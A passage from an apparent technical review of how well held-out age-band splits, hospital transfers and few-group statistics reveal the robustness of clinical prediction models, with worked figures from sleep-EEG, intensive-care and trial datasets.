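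Age bands can have the same problem because they mix many kinds of patient. In the lung example with two equally informative inputs, suppose the equipment is as informative as before for 90% of the over-80s but has the reverse meaning for the other 10%, perhaps because they come from a ward with different routines. The model that uses both inputs is then wrong for about half of the smaller group, but it still scores 87.9% on the whole band, compared with 84.1% for the model that uses only the lung. The reversed group would have to reach 19% of the band before the lung-only model scored higher overall. The sleep data include 16 people over 80, so 10% of that band is one or two people.

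### Were the subsets chosen to fail?

An obvious objection is that anyone who searches 71,433 images for the ones on which good models do badly will find some. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues offer several answers:

- They chose each subset using one set of models and calculated the final correlation on others. When the two sets came from different families of network, the effect on X-rays was weaker but still negative.
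- Random subsets of any substantial size kept the strong positive correlation.
- The images that most models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, so the subsets are not simply the hardest images.
- The subsets chosen at different sizes overlapped more than chance would produce.

The first answer is the most convincing, since a subset that only fitted the quirks of some models should not work for new ones. The comparison with hard images is weaker. If every model gets an image wrong, accuracy on it does not vary and so cannot correlate with anything. The comparison also does not rule out wrong labels on some images, which would lower the scores of better models for giving the right answer.

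None of the answers shows that most people in a subset are at risk. Suppose a better model corrects 100 of a weaker model's errors on 1,000 patients and makes 40 new ones, so it is six points more accurate. If we remove 230 patients, including all 100 whose errors were corrected, the better model is about five points less accurate than the weaker one on the remaining 770 (77% of the group), although it does worse on only 40 of them. If other models make the same 40 errors, that is good evidence of a shared weakness, but it affects 40 patients, not 770. The correlation does not measure the size of the loss either, since a small decline can be very consistent.

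Another limitation for a hospital is that the subsets are lists of particular images, with no rule for deciding which new patients belong in them. Testing the finding on new patients would require a description fixed in advance, such as "patients with pleural disease". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of aggregation, and in the published conference abstract that it "can be" one. The evidence better supports "can be".

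### Checks to run on a group split

A team that finds little or no drop on a held-out age band can run these checks before treating the result as evidence of robustness:

1. Compare the model with one trained on all the groups. If the two do equally well on the held-out group, as in the unchanged eICU data, there is no loss for a robust method to prevent, and the split cannot rank such methods.
2. List the likely shortcuts, such as treatment equipment or the ordering of a test, and measure how strongly each one predicts the outcome in every group. If a shortcut keeps more than about half its strength in the held-out group, expect the split to reward models that use it.
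3. Train the model with and without each suspected shortcut. If the version without it never wins on the held-out group, good accuracy there does not show that the full model ignores it.
4. Plant a shortcut of known strength and reverse it in the held-out group. A test that misses a planted reversal is unlikely to detect a natural one. The same trick can check methods for explaining a model's decisions. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) planted a feature whose correlation with the label was −0.8 in training and about +0.6 in testing, to see whether such methods pick out what the model really uses.
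5. Plot in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy for many models of similar quality that differ in how much they can use the shortcut, and calculate the rank correlation as well as the ordinary one. A steadily rising line is a warning that the split may be harmless.
6. Break the held-out group down by diagnosis, sex, treatment and equipment, using categories chosen in advance, and report how many people each contains. If a search through the results suggests a new category, test it on new patients.
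7. Use real outcomes from the held-out group. Some methods estimate accuracy on a new group without them, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations, which is where a warning would be most useful.

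## Do splits inside one dataset predict failure elsewhere?

When researchers train a model on a hospital's younger patients and test it on the older ones, the patients change but the hospital does not. A model can rely on the hospital's equipment or habits without losing any accuracy on the held-out group. Moving to a later year or to another hospital changes different things:

| | Older patients, same hospital | Later years, same hospital | New hospital |
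|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' ages | Different by design | Usually similar | Often similar |
| Equipment and laboratory methods | Same | Sometimes replaced | Usually different |
| Diagnosis codes and record software | Same | Can change suddenly | Often different |
| Staff, beds and treatment protocols | Mostly the same | Change gradually | Different |
| Admission rules | Same, though they may select old and young differently | May change | Different |

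Differences between hospitals can be large. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, compared the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV with the many American hospitals in eICU. In the first 48 hours of intensive care, staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, for 99% of patients in Boston and 65% in eICU. They measured lactate in 68% of patients in Boston and 36% in eICU.

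The outcome a model predicts can depend on the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models developed on data from many institutions did much worse at one new site, while models built in the same way from that site's own data did well. This is probably because a child's move to intensive care depends partly on free beds, nursing capacity and local protocols.

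### Later years at the same hospital

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of changes over time, used hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, which, to protect privacy, gives only a three-year range for each admission. Yao and colleagues trained models on the diagnosis and treatment codes of patients admitted in 2008–2013 and tested them on later admissions, up to 2019. For the domain-generalisation methods, they treated overlapping windows of years as domains.

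| Method and test period | Death in hospital (AUC) | Readmission within 15 days (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, new cases from 2008–2013 | 0.909 | 73.0% |
| ERM, later years | 0.729 | 61.3% |
| CORAL, later years | 0.780 | 57.3% |
| GroupDRO, later years | 0.769 | 56.1% |
| IRM, later years | 0.762 | 56.5% |

ERM's AUC fell by 18 points on deaths, and its accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on readmissions. The three specialised methods did three to five points better than ERM on deaths but four to five points worse on readmissions. Even the gain on deaths is doubtful, because ERM's AUC in later years had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs.

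These losses are not typical, because Yao and colleagues chose only tasks with a substantial drop. Uddin and colleagues found no drop at the same hospital when they predicted deaths from vital signs and laboratory results. They trained their models on data from 2008–2016, and every model scored slightly higher on patients from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022 than on new patients from the training years.

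The inputs may explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues describe theirs as ninth-edition international disease codes, but American hospitals switched to the tenth edition in October 2015, during the study's test period. The switch, or an imperfect conversion of later codes, could have caused part of the loss. It would not have changed the meaning of measurements such as heart rate. Uddin and colleagues excluded diagnosis codes because hospitals typically assign them at discharge, too late for a prediction at 48 hours. The patients also differed, because Uddin and colleagues included only people who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care.

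Testing a model on later years at one hospital can give some idea of how fast its performance will decline at another. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tracked models trained at Mass General Brigham in Boston, both there and at Duke. One transfer-learning method, TransGLM, lost 6.5% of its performance in two years in Boston and 5.7% at Duke. After eight years, it had lost 18.0% in Boston and 24.8% at Duke. The Duke figures compare older models with a newly trained Boston model, also tested at Duke, so they exclude any performance lost by moving a model between hospitals.

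### From Boston to 205 other hospitals

Uddin and colleagues measured that immediate loss. They applied their models, without retraining, to 54,696 patients from 205 eICU hospitals:

| Model | AUC in Boston, 2008–2016 | Change in Boston, 2020–2022 (points) | Change in eICU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.890 | +1.3 | −7.1 |
| Revised graph network | 0.878 | +1.8 | −6.9 |
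| Logistic regression | 0.870 | +1.7 | −14.1 |
| Earlier graph network | 0.820 | +2.6 | −12.1 |

Results from the later years in Boston did not predict these losses. Logistic regression and the revised graph network gained almost the same amount there, yet logistic regression lost twice as much in eICU. The Boston tests ranked the four models correctly, so they were useful for choosing a model but not for predicting its accuracy elsewhere.

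An age split would probably have missed the problem too, because the median age was 68 in the training data and 66 in eICU. The share of men was about 55% in both. Missing measurements look more important. An average of five revised graph networks had an AUC of 0.852 for eICU patients with a recorded coma score and 0.775 for those without one, but other differences between these two groups may explain part of the gap.

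Calibration was also more stable over time than across hospitals. The revised network's calibration was corrected using Boston data. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was then between 0.90 and 0.98 on all the Boston test sets but 0.72 in eICU, where its predictions were too extreme. Uddin and colleagues did not train a model on eICU, so AUC may have fallen partly because deaths there are harder to predict, whatever the training data.

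Simple models can transfer better than complex ones. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that logistic regression transferred more reliably than boosted trees between MIMIC-IV and a European university hospital. The logistic regression in Uddin and colleagues' study included indicators for missing measurements, and these indicators could mislead a model at hospitals that order fewer tests.

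### Four intensive-care sources

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained models on each source they tested to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They used data from 334,812 intensive-care stays in the Netherlands (AUMCdb), Switzerland (HiRID) and the United States (eICU and MIMIC-IV), which they converted to a common format.

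The largest fall in AUC was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch data and tested on eICU. A model trained on all three sources other than eICU scored 0.804 on eICU. In general, training on the pooled sources worked about as well as training on the best single one, which is useful because a hospital seldom knows in advance which source will suit it best.

For each task, this table shows the sources where models trained on local data had the highest and lowest AUC:

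| Task | Tested on | Trained on the same source | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |

Five of the six losses are between three and five points, but the Swiss kidney-injury model loses 14 points. The median age is 65 in all four sources, so again age cannot explain much. The sources differ much more in other ways. Surgical admissions made up 72% of the Dutch data but 19% of eICU, and kidney injury occurred in 19% of Dutch stays but 38% of eICU stays.

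Comparison with local models also shows losses that are missed when a model's score on new data is compared only with its score on the original data. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored about 0.75 there and 0.77 on MIMIC-IV, about five points below the 0.82 reached by a model trained on MIMIC-IV.

None of the five domain-generalisation methods that Rockenschaub and colleagues tried consistently beat ERM. VREx raised the AUC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss data but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 on eICU. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ERM and was better in two of 12 comparisons. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) reports better results for an invariance method, which gained 2.3 points at one held-out hospital and cut the calibration error by 29%. But VREx would also have looked successful if Rockenschaub and colleagues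 had tested it only on kidney injury in the Swiss data.

### Looking for an unusual hospital

Models seem to transfer between hospitals much more easily within eICU. In the planted-shortcut experiments, a model trained without patients from the South did as well there as one trained with them. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, therefore searched the database for hospitals where models fail.

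They kept 127 hospitals with at least 50 patients each and held out one at a time, a design related to what statisticians call internal–external cross-validation. They ranked the hospitals by the drop in AUC between new patients at the training hospitals and patients at the held-out one. From the fifth of hospitals with the largest drops, they used the biggest for testing and the rest for validation. Finally, they compared three models of death in hospital:

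| Training data | AUC with all available data (95% interval) | AUC with equal amounts of data |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals only | 0.71 (0.63–0.79) | 0.68 |
| Test hospitals only | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) | 0.67 |
| All hospitals | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) | 0.69 |

All three scored far below the 0.88 that models reached on patients from the South, but training on the test hospitals barely helped. The patients there may be harder to predict. Chance may also have affected which hospitals were selected. With a death rate of 11%, a hospital with 50 patients has five or six deaths, so its AUC depends heavily on luck, and selecting the hospitals with the worst results tends to pick unlucky ones. The intervals are also wide enough that training on the test hospitals could have a real benefit of several points, so Spathis and Hyland call the findings inconclusive.

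Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU has so many hospitals that almost every held-out hospital resembles one in the training data. This would fit with models trained only in Boston losing much more performance. Leaving out one hospital from a large network may therefore be a mild test of a model that will later be used outside that network.

A model can pass a test at new hospitals by relying on a shortcut that all of them share. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, used blood-clotting results from hospitals with the same model of analyser. For valvular heart disease, the AUC was 0.949 at two held-out hospitals and 0.950 in ordinary cross-validation. Identical equipment may have helped keep these scores close. The key input was a clotting measure that rises when patients take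 anticoagulants, as many people with valve disease do. A model could therefore detect the treatment instead of the disease, as with chest tubes in X-rays, and still do well at new hospitals.

### Five schizophrenia trials

Clinical trials control treatment and measurement more closely than hospitals do, so models might transfer more easily between them. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five trials of antipsychotic drugs. One enrolled teenagers, one enrolled older adults, one enrolled adults in their first episode of schizophrenia, and two enrolled adults with chronic illness. The researchers used 217 variables to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks.

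| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| New patients from the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from one other trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Held-out trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 72% to 60% comes from overfitting, which ordinary cross-validation reveals. Testing on a different trial lowers the score by another six points. That loss is small compared with those in the hospital studies, but the models were only ten points above chance before it. The editor's summary in *Science* exaggerates the contrast by describing performance within one dataset as perfect.

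Besides age and stage of illness, the trials differed in remission rate, which ranged from 24% in older adults to 47% in first episodes. Yet Chekroud and colleagues found little sign of transfer even between the most similar trials, so differences in age or stage cannot fully explain the poor transfer. The three successful transfers were all between trials in adults aged 18 and over, but this pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of improvement.

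Their other explanations include missing information, such as patients' social circumstances, and details of how each trial recruited and treated people. The same recruitment rules apply to every patient in a trial, so a model trained on that trial cannot learn what difference the rules make, and splitting the trial by age would not reveal it. The lymphoma models moved from a trial to ordinary care without a visible loss of performance, so the result does not apply to every disease.

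### Measuring both drops for the same model

To find out whether an age split predicts failure elsewhere, researchers need a drop on a held-out age group and a drop at a new site for the same model. A limited search up to late 2026 found no study that reports both, although one may exist. Several come close:

- *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* splits data from seven hospitals by age and also by half-year, but does not hold out a hospital.
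- *BEDS-Bench* (2021) compares adults and newborns in the MIMIC data with children in another database. The move from adults to children therefore changes the health system along with age.
- *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trains a model at one eICU hospital and tests it at three others chosen for differences in age, race or ethnicity. This also changes the hospital and the patients together.
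- *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests a model on other X-ray collections and reports results by age and sex, but keeps every group in training.
- *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) does much the same for models that AI agents built. At new hospitals, the agents' models kept 41% to 63% of their normalised score on sepsis and close to 100% on an eICU task. The agents checked performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments.

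The brain-imaging study found larger losses between studies than between age bands, but it used different models for the two comparisons.

Testing on a held-out part of a dataset does not replace testing at a new site. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) makes this point about the three walking cohorts that Fu and colleagues also used. Holding out a whole cohort instead of individual people raised one network's prediction error from 0.196 to 0.215. The paper classes this as an internal shift because all three cohorts belong to one dataset. The cohorts differ in age and in how researchers recorded them.

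The data for a direct test already exist. Cheng and colleagues had both MIMIC-IV, which covers Boston patients, and eICU, but pooled them before splitting at age 75. They could train a model on Boston patients aged 75 or under, then test it on new Boston patients in that age group, older Boston patients, and both age groups in eICU. The comparison would also need reference models trained on all ages in Boston and on eICU.

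One model would give only one drop in performance on older patients and one drop elsewhere, which isn't enough to show whether the first predicts the second. The researchers would need many models that differ in how much they rely on local habits, and preferably several outcomes and external sites. They could then check whether the models that lose the most performance on older patients also lose the most elsewhere.

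There is some reason to expect splits inside one dataset to predict failure elsewhere. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at external hospitals into those who resembled the development data and those who did not. Performance was markedly worse for the second group, and the usual overall score hid the difference. If the unfamiliar patients at a new hospital are mostly older, an age split could predict part of the drop in performance, but not a drop among familiar kinds of patient whose doctors order different tests.

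### What the reporting guidelines ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that papers on clinical prediction models should report. These include performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, such as age groups. They also include any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, and a comparison of how the important predictors are distributed in the two datasets.

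*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents TRIPOD-Cluster, an older checklist for models developed or validated on data from several hospitals, regions or studies. Under this checklist, papers should report performance in each of these clusters, with uncertainty intervals, as well as overall. They should also report how much performance varies between clusters and describe any planned subgroup analyses. Patients in a cluster tend to be alike partly because they share staff, procedures and methods of measurement. Age bands usually include patients from several clusters, so they fit better under subgroup analysis.

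Neither checklist clearly covers testing on a held-out age group. Collins and colleagues define internal validation as testing a model on the population used to develop it. People over 80 are a different population from people under 80, but both groups come from the same hospital. The clearest solution is to describe the design in full and avoid calling it external validation.

Neither checklist requires a test at another site, because both cover how researchers report a study, not how they design it. A team that holds out the over-80s at one hospital could therefore complete every applicable item with no evidence about a second hospital.

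## How much three to five groups can show

The over-80s in the sleep data contribute 52,838 thirty-second segments. The segments come from 16 people, and those 16 people are one group.

### Segments, people and groups

Each of these numbers limits a different conclusion:

| What researchers count | Number among the over-80s | What a larger number would make more precise |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 52,838 | Accuracy on these particular 16 people |
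| People | 16 | Accuracy on other people over 80 |
| Groups | 1 | Accuracy on some other group that the model has never seen |

Segments from one sleeper resemble each other, so the standard error of ERM's 64.2% accuracy on the over-80s is larger than the 0.2 points it would be if segments were independent. The published results do not report how much accuracy varies from person to person. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the standard error with 16 people would be 8/√16, or 2 points, ten times as large, and the 95% interval would be about ±4.3 points. Longer recordings of the same people would hardly narrow that interval. Neither more segments nor more people over 80 would show how much accuracy varies between groups.

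The published error for the over-80s, 0.3 points, describes how much the average over the three hyperparameter searches by Gagnon-Audet and colleagues would vary if the searches were repeated. The held-out group contained the same 16 people each time. With enough repeats this error would shrink towards zero, even if another 16 people over 80 had quite different sleep.

The reported error for the average over all four age bands is 0.8 points, which matches the simple mean of the four bands' errors. If the searches for different bands are independent, the standard error of the average is smaller, about 0.5 points, but it still covers only chance variation in training.

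### An interval from four scores

ERM's held-out scores are 65.9%, 70.6%, 68.5% and 64.2%. Their mean is 67.3% and their standard deviation is 2.8 points. If the four bands were independent draws from a normally distributed population of groups, the 95% intervals would be:

- for the mean over all groups: 67.3 ± 3.18 × 2.82 / √4, or ±4.5 points
- for one new group: 67.3 ± 3.18 × 2.82 × √(1 + 1/4), or ±10.0 points

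The multiplier 3.18 comes from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known, but four scores give only a rough estimate of it. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

With the same standard deviation and other numbers of groups, the intervals would be:

| Groups | Mean over all groups | One new group |
|---|---|---|
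| 3 | ±7.0 | ±14.0 |
| 4 | ±4.5 | ±10.0 |
| 5 | ±3.5 | ±8.6 |
| 10 | ±2.0 | ±6.7 |
| 20 | ±1.3 | ±6.1 |

The interval for a new group never falls below ±5.5 points, because the groups really do differ (or their scores do, for whatever reason).

Leave-one-group-out breaks the independence assumption. Any two of the four models share two of their three training bands, and each band serves as test data for one model and training data for the other three. If the staff who marked one band's sleep stages made many mistakes, that band's own score would fall, and so might the other three. A fall that all the scores share does not add to the spread between them, so the usual formula misses it. If every pair of m scores has correlation ρ, the interval for the mean should be wider by a factor of

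√[(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

With four groups and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the interval widens by a factor of 1.41, from ±4.5 to ±6.3 points, but ρ can't be estimated from four scores.

Four scores are also too few to check normality. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which does not require it. Even if the true mean and standard deviation were exactly 67.3 and 2.8, the inequality would guarantee only that at least 95% of groups score above 55.0%. If the scores were normally distributed, 95% of groups would score above 62.6%.

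### Comparing two methods group by group

Comparing two methods on the same groups is easier than estimating accuracy, because the difficulty of each group cancels out. Spectral decoupling beat ERM in all four age bands, by 4.0, 2.6, 0.7 and 3.0 points. IB-ERM also beat ERM in all four, by 3.5, 2.0, 1.3 and 2.0 points.

The sign test counts only which method did better in each band. If two methods were equally good, each would do better in a given band half the time, and one of them would do better in all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the smallest two-sided p-value that four groups can give, however large the differences. The smallest is 0.063 with five groups and 0.031 with six, so at least six groups are needed to get below the usual 0.05 threshold.

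A paired t-test also uses the size of the differences. Spectral decoupling's average gain is 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.8 and a p-value of 0.035. IB-ERM's is 2.2 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.7 and a p-value of 0.018. Both results depend on the differences being independent and normally distributed, which is hard to verify with only four differences.

Both methods also stood out among the nine compared. If all nine were equally good and every ranking of them was equally likely in each band, at least one of the eight alternatives would beat ERM in all four bands 29% of the time, and two or more would do so 12% of the time. The simplest correction for eight comparisons divides the significance threshold by eight, lowering it from 0.05 to about 0.006. Neither t-test result meets this threshold. A method that won in every group would need nine groups to meet it on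 the sign test.

Pooling the three EEG datasets in the same benchmark gives 12 groups: the four age bands, the five sleep machines, and three research groups' recordings of people imagining hand movements. Spectral decoupling beat ERM in 8 of the 12, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.39). IB-ERM beat ERM in 10 of the 12 (p = 0.04), but five of its six wins outside the age bands were by less than 0.6 points. This is a reasonable case for trying IB-ERM on another dataset, but it doesn't meet the corrected threshold.

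### The chance of a worse group

A hospital may care less about a model's average performance than about whether the model could do worse on the next group than on any group so far. This question can be answered without assuming a normal distribution if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the groups was equally likely.

Suppose researchers have tested m groups and will test one more. If the m + 1 scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, each group is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new group will be the worst with probability 1/(m + 1). After four groups, that probability is one in five. To be 95% sure that the next group will not score below the worst one so far, the researchers need at least 19 groups, because 1/(m + 1) must be at most 0.05. Even with 19 groups, this calculation does not limit how far below the previous worst score a new group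 could fall.

The calculation is exact when researchers train one model on separate data and score it on every group. It is approximate in leave-one-group-out testing, because each tested model is trained on m − 1 groups, while the model for the new group would be trained on all m.

The larger problem is that age bands are not exchangeable, because they have a fixed order. The bands 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 also leave no fifth adult band to test, and children would be a very different kind of group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) states the usual assumption that groups are exchangeable draws from a common population, and adds that a group's size must carry no information about its distribution. In the sleep data, the bands shrink steadily with age, from 32 people to 16, so a band's size identifies its age.

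Hospitals are a better fit, at least if the ones in the dataset resemble the ones that might later adopt the model. For age, it makes more sense to treat the four bands as the only ones of interest. The test then estimates how well the model does on other people in those bands, and the uncertainty depends on the number of people. With the same assumed spread of 8 points between people, the mean over the four bands has an interval of about ±1.6 points, not counting random variation between training runs. This is much narrower than ±4.5, but it doesn't support any claim about a fifth group.

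### How many groups a method needs to learn from

The number of groups limits both what researchers can conclude from a test and what a training method such as IRM can learn by comparing groups.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many groups IRM needs in a simple model. The outcome is +1 or −1. Given the outcome, the stable features have the same distribution in every group, while the distribution of the d environmental features changes between groups. All features are normally distributed, the data are a linear mixture of them, and each group has unlimited data. If the number of training groups E is greater than d, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. If E is d or less, IRM relies on the environmental features.

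For example, suppose there are two environmental features. In one training group, sick people score 2 units higher than healthy people on the first feature and 1 unit higher on the second. In another, they score 1 and 2 units higher, and the noise is equal in both groups. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum is 3 units higher in sick people in both groups, so IRM can wrongly treat the sum as a stable feature. In a new group where sick people score 1 unit lower on each feature, the sum is lower in sick people instead of higher. Adding a third training group where sick people score 1 unit higher on each feature would reveal that the sum is unstable, because the difference there is only 2. No other weighting of the two features gives the same difference in all three groups.

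Holding out one of four age bands leaves three for training, so by this condition IRM could handle at most two environmental features. A 30-second EEG segment with four channels sampled 100 times a second contains 12,000 numbers, and very likely more than two independent aspects of them change with age.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced IRM, had already acknowledged that its guarantee needs the number of groups to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the model's representation. It called this requirement pessimistic because two groups were often enough in its experiments. Colored MNIST may be one reason for this optimism. It has two training domains and one shortcut, so it would satisfy Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition if their linear model applied.

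Rosenfeld and colleagues have a bleaker result for nonlinear data. They show that a predictor can be almost optimal under the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training groups, yet make the same predictions as ERM in nearly every case on groups far enough from the training ones. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label reverses in those groups, the predictor is almost always wrong.

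A different algorithm can manage with far fewer groups. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that the number can grow with the logarithm of the number of unstable features, written d_s. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. It takes a few training groups that it has not used before.
2. It looks for the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the outcome, is the same in all of these groups.
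3. It discards everything else and repeats the process with new groups, until only as many dimensions remain as there are stable features.

Each round must use new groups, because an unstable combination that matches by coincidence across one set of groups, as the sum did in the example, is unlikely to match across the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the dimensions. If each round halved the number of unstable features, removing 1,000 of them would take about ten rounds. Each round needs at least two groups, so ten rounds would need at least 20, and the theorem's constants may well require more. Three training bands are enough for one round.

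The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm is given the number of stable features, that each group has unlimited data, and that the covariances of the unstable features vary randomly from group to group. In the same setting, ERM and IRM can fail with d_s or fewer groups. Chen and colleagues mention another algorithm that needs only a constant number of groups, but they describe it as extremely brittle and dependent on their model of the data.

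Li and colleagues drop the distinction between stable and unstable features. They treat domains as independent draws from a population and bound the average error on a new one. With n training domains and m cases in each, the bound is the training error plus terms for the complexity of the model and two terms for chance:

3√[ln(2/δ) / (2mn)] + 3√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

Adding cases to each domain shrinks only the term that contains m. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.025) and with three training domains, the other term alone is 2.6, although the error can't exceed 1. That term falls below 1 with 20 domains and to 0.1 with about 2,000. Bounds like this have to hold even for very awkward problems, so real models usually do much better. The bound is useful for showing that halving this term takes four times as many domains.

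Their bound also implies that a model meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for new cases from familiar domains, because it can overfit to the domains as well as to the cases. In their experiments with linear models, holding out whole training domains was a better way to choose the regularisation strength than holding out cases. With three age bands, that choice would be based on three scores, one for each held-out band.

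### When one more group changes the result

The theorems count groups, but what the groups contain matters at least as much. Salaudeen and Koyejo, in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, tested this by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Colour matches the label 10% of the time in the held-out domain, and the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time everywhere. These are the accuracies on that domain, with settings chosen on test-domain data:

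| How often colour matches the label in each training domain | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 71.4% |

ERM, IRM and VREx scored lower with an added domain in which colour still predicts the label fairly well. Adding a domain in which colour usually predicts the wrong label raised ERM's score a great deal and brought GroupDRO close to the 75% that shape alone allows.

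As with the artificial waves, the averages explain much of this. Across the training domains, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the top row, 80% in the middle one and 63% in the bottom one, so shape is the better guide only in the bottom row. ERM's 52.6% suggests that it only partly learned to use shape. The choice of settings also raised the scores. With the original domains and no test-domain data, ERM, IRM, VREx and GroupDRO all scored about 10%.

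Dividing the people under 80 into more age bands, like adding the 70% domain, may not help much, because a shortcut that works for 45-year-olds probably works for 50-year-olds too. A group from a ward with different routines could be more useful than several extra age bands.

### Summaries that allow for differences between groups

Internal–external cross-validation is leave-one-group-out validation followed by a meta-analysis of the results. Researchers treat each group's measured score as the sum of an overall mean, that group's real difference from the mean, and sampling error. They then fit a random-effects model to estimate τ, the standard deviation of the real differences, and use it to calculate a prediction interval for a new group's score.

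The simplest estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed scores minus the average variance due to sampling error. For ERM on the age bands, the observed variance is 8.0. If accuracy varies by 8 points between people, sampling people and random variation in training account for about 3.9 of it, which leaves 4.1, so τ is about 2 points. If accuracy varied by 13 points between people, sampling error would account for all the variance and the estimate of τ would be zero. The four scores alone therefore can't show whether accuracy really differs between age bands.

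The prediction interval hardly improves. For a τ of 2 points, it is between ±8 and ±11 points, depending on the convention used for the degrees of freedom. The method takes little work beyond leave-one-group-out, as long as researchers record accuracy for each person, which most age-band studies do not report. The method is much more useful for a database with many hospitals, such as eICU.

One test designed for data with few clusters flips the signs of the group-by-group differences between two methods in every possible pattern, then checks how extreme the real result is among them. Four groups have only 16 patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, the same as for the sign test. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the groups with replacement, gives a narrower interval for ERM's mean, about ±2.4 points instead of ±4.5, but only because it underestimates the spread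 and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. Methods designed for few clusters correct such errors, and their main drawback is lower statistical power.

### Prediction sets for a new group

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on data kept out of training to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends this guarantee to a case from a new group if the groups are exchangeable.

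*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. One covers a single case from a new group, so it holds on average over groups and can fail badly in some. The other covers the whole sample from a new group, which is closer to what a hospital needs when it starts treating a new kind of patient.

Both need at least 19 calibration groups to support 95% coverage. For a single case, the natural approach gives the unseen group the same weight as each calibration group and assumes the worst about it. With four calibration groups, the unseen group has a fifth of the weight, so any set meant to cover 95% of segments must list all six sleep stages, which is valid but useless. Four groups can support at most 80% coverage, and the model needs separate groups to train on.

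A hospital can get more informative prediction sets by labelling some cases from the new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* combines the first few observations from a new group with complete data from earlier ones. The labelling takes extra work, and the group is then no longer unseen.

### Finer age bands

Cutting the same 100 sleepers into 19 bands would give more groups, but each band would contain only about five people. With the assumed spread of 8 points, each band's score would have a standard error of 3.6. The search for one training method would also grow from 240 networks to 1,140.

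The test would also become easier, because with bands of about four years the model could interpolate almost everywhere. Neighbouring bands would have similar scores, and 19 correlated scores contain much less information than 19 independent ones.

It may be better to keep the broad bands for training and testing, and plot each held-out person's accuracy against their age. This uses all 100 people and could show whether accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly at some age. The trend may not hold for people outside the ages studied.

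### Treating each patient as a domain

In *ManyDG*, Yang, Westover and Sun (2023) treat every patient as a separate domain. They assume that there are many patients, for example more than 50, and that all of them are drawn from a common distribution. The second assumption is more plausible for patients than for age bands.

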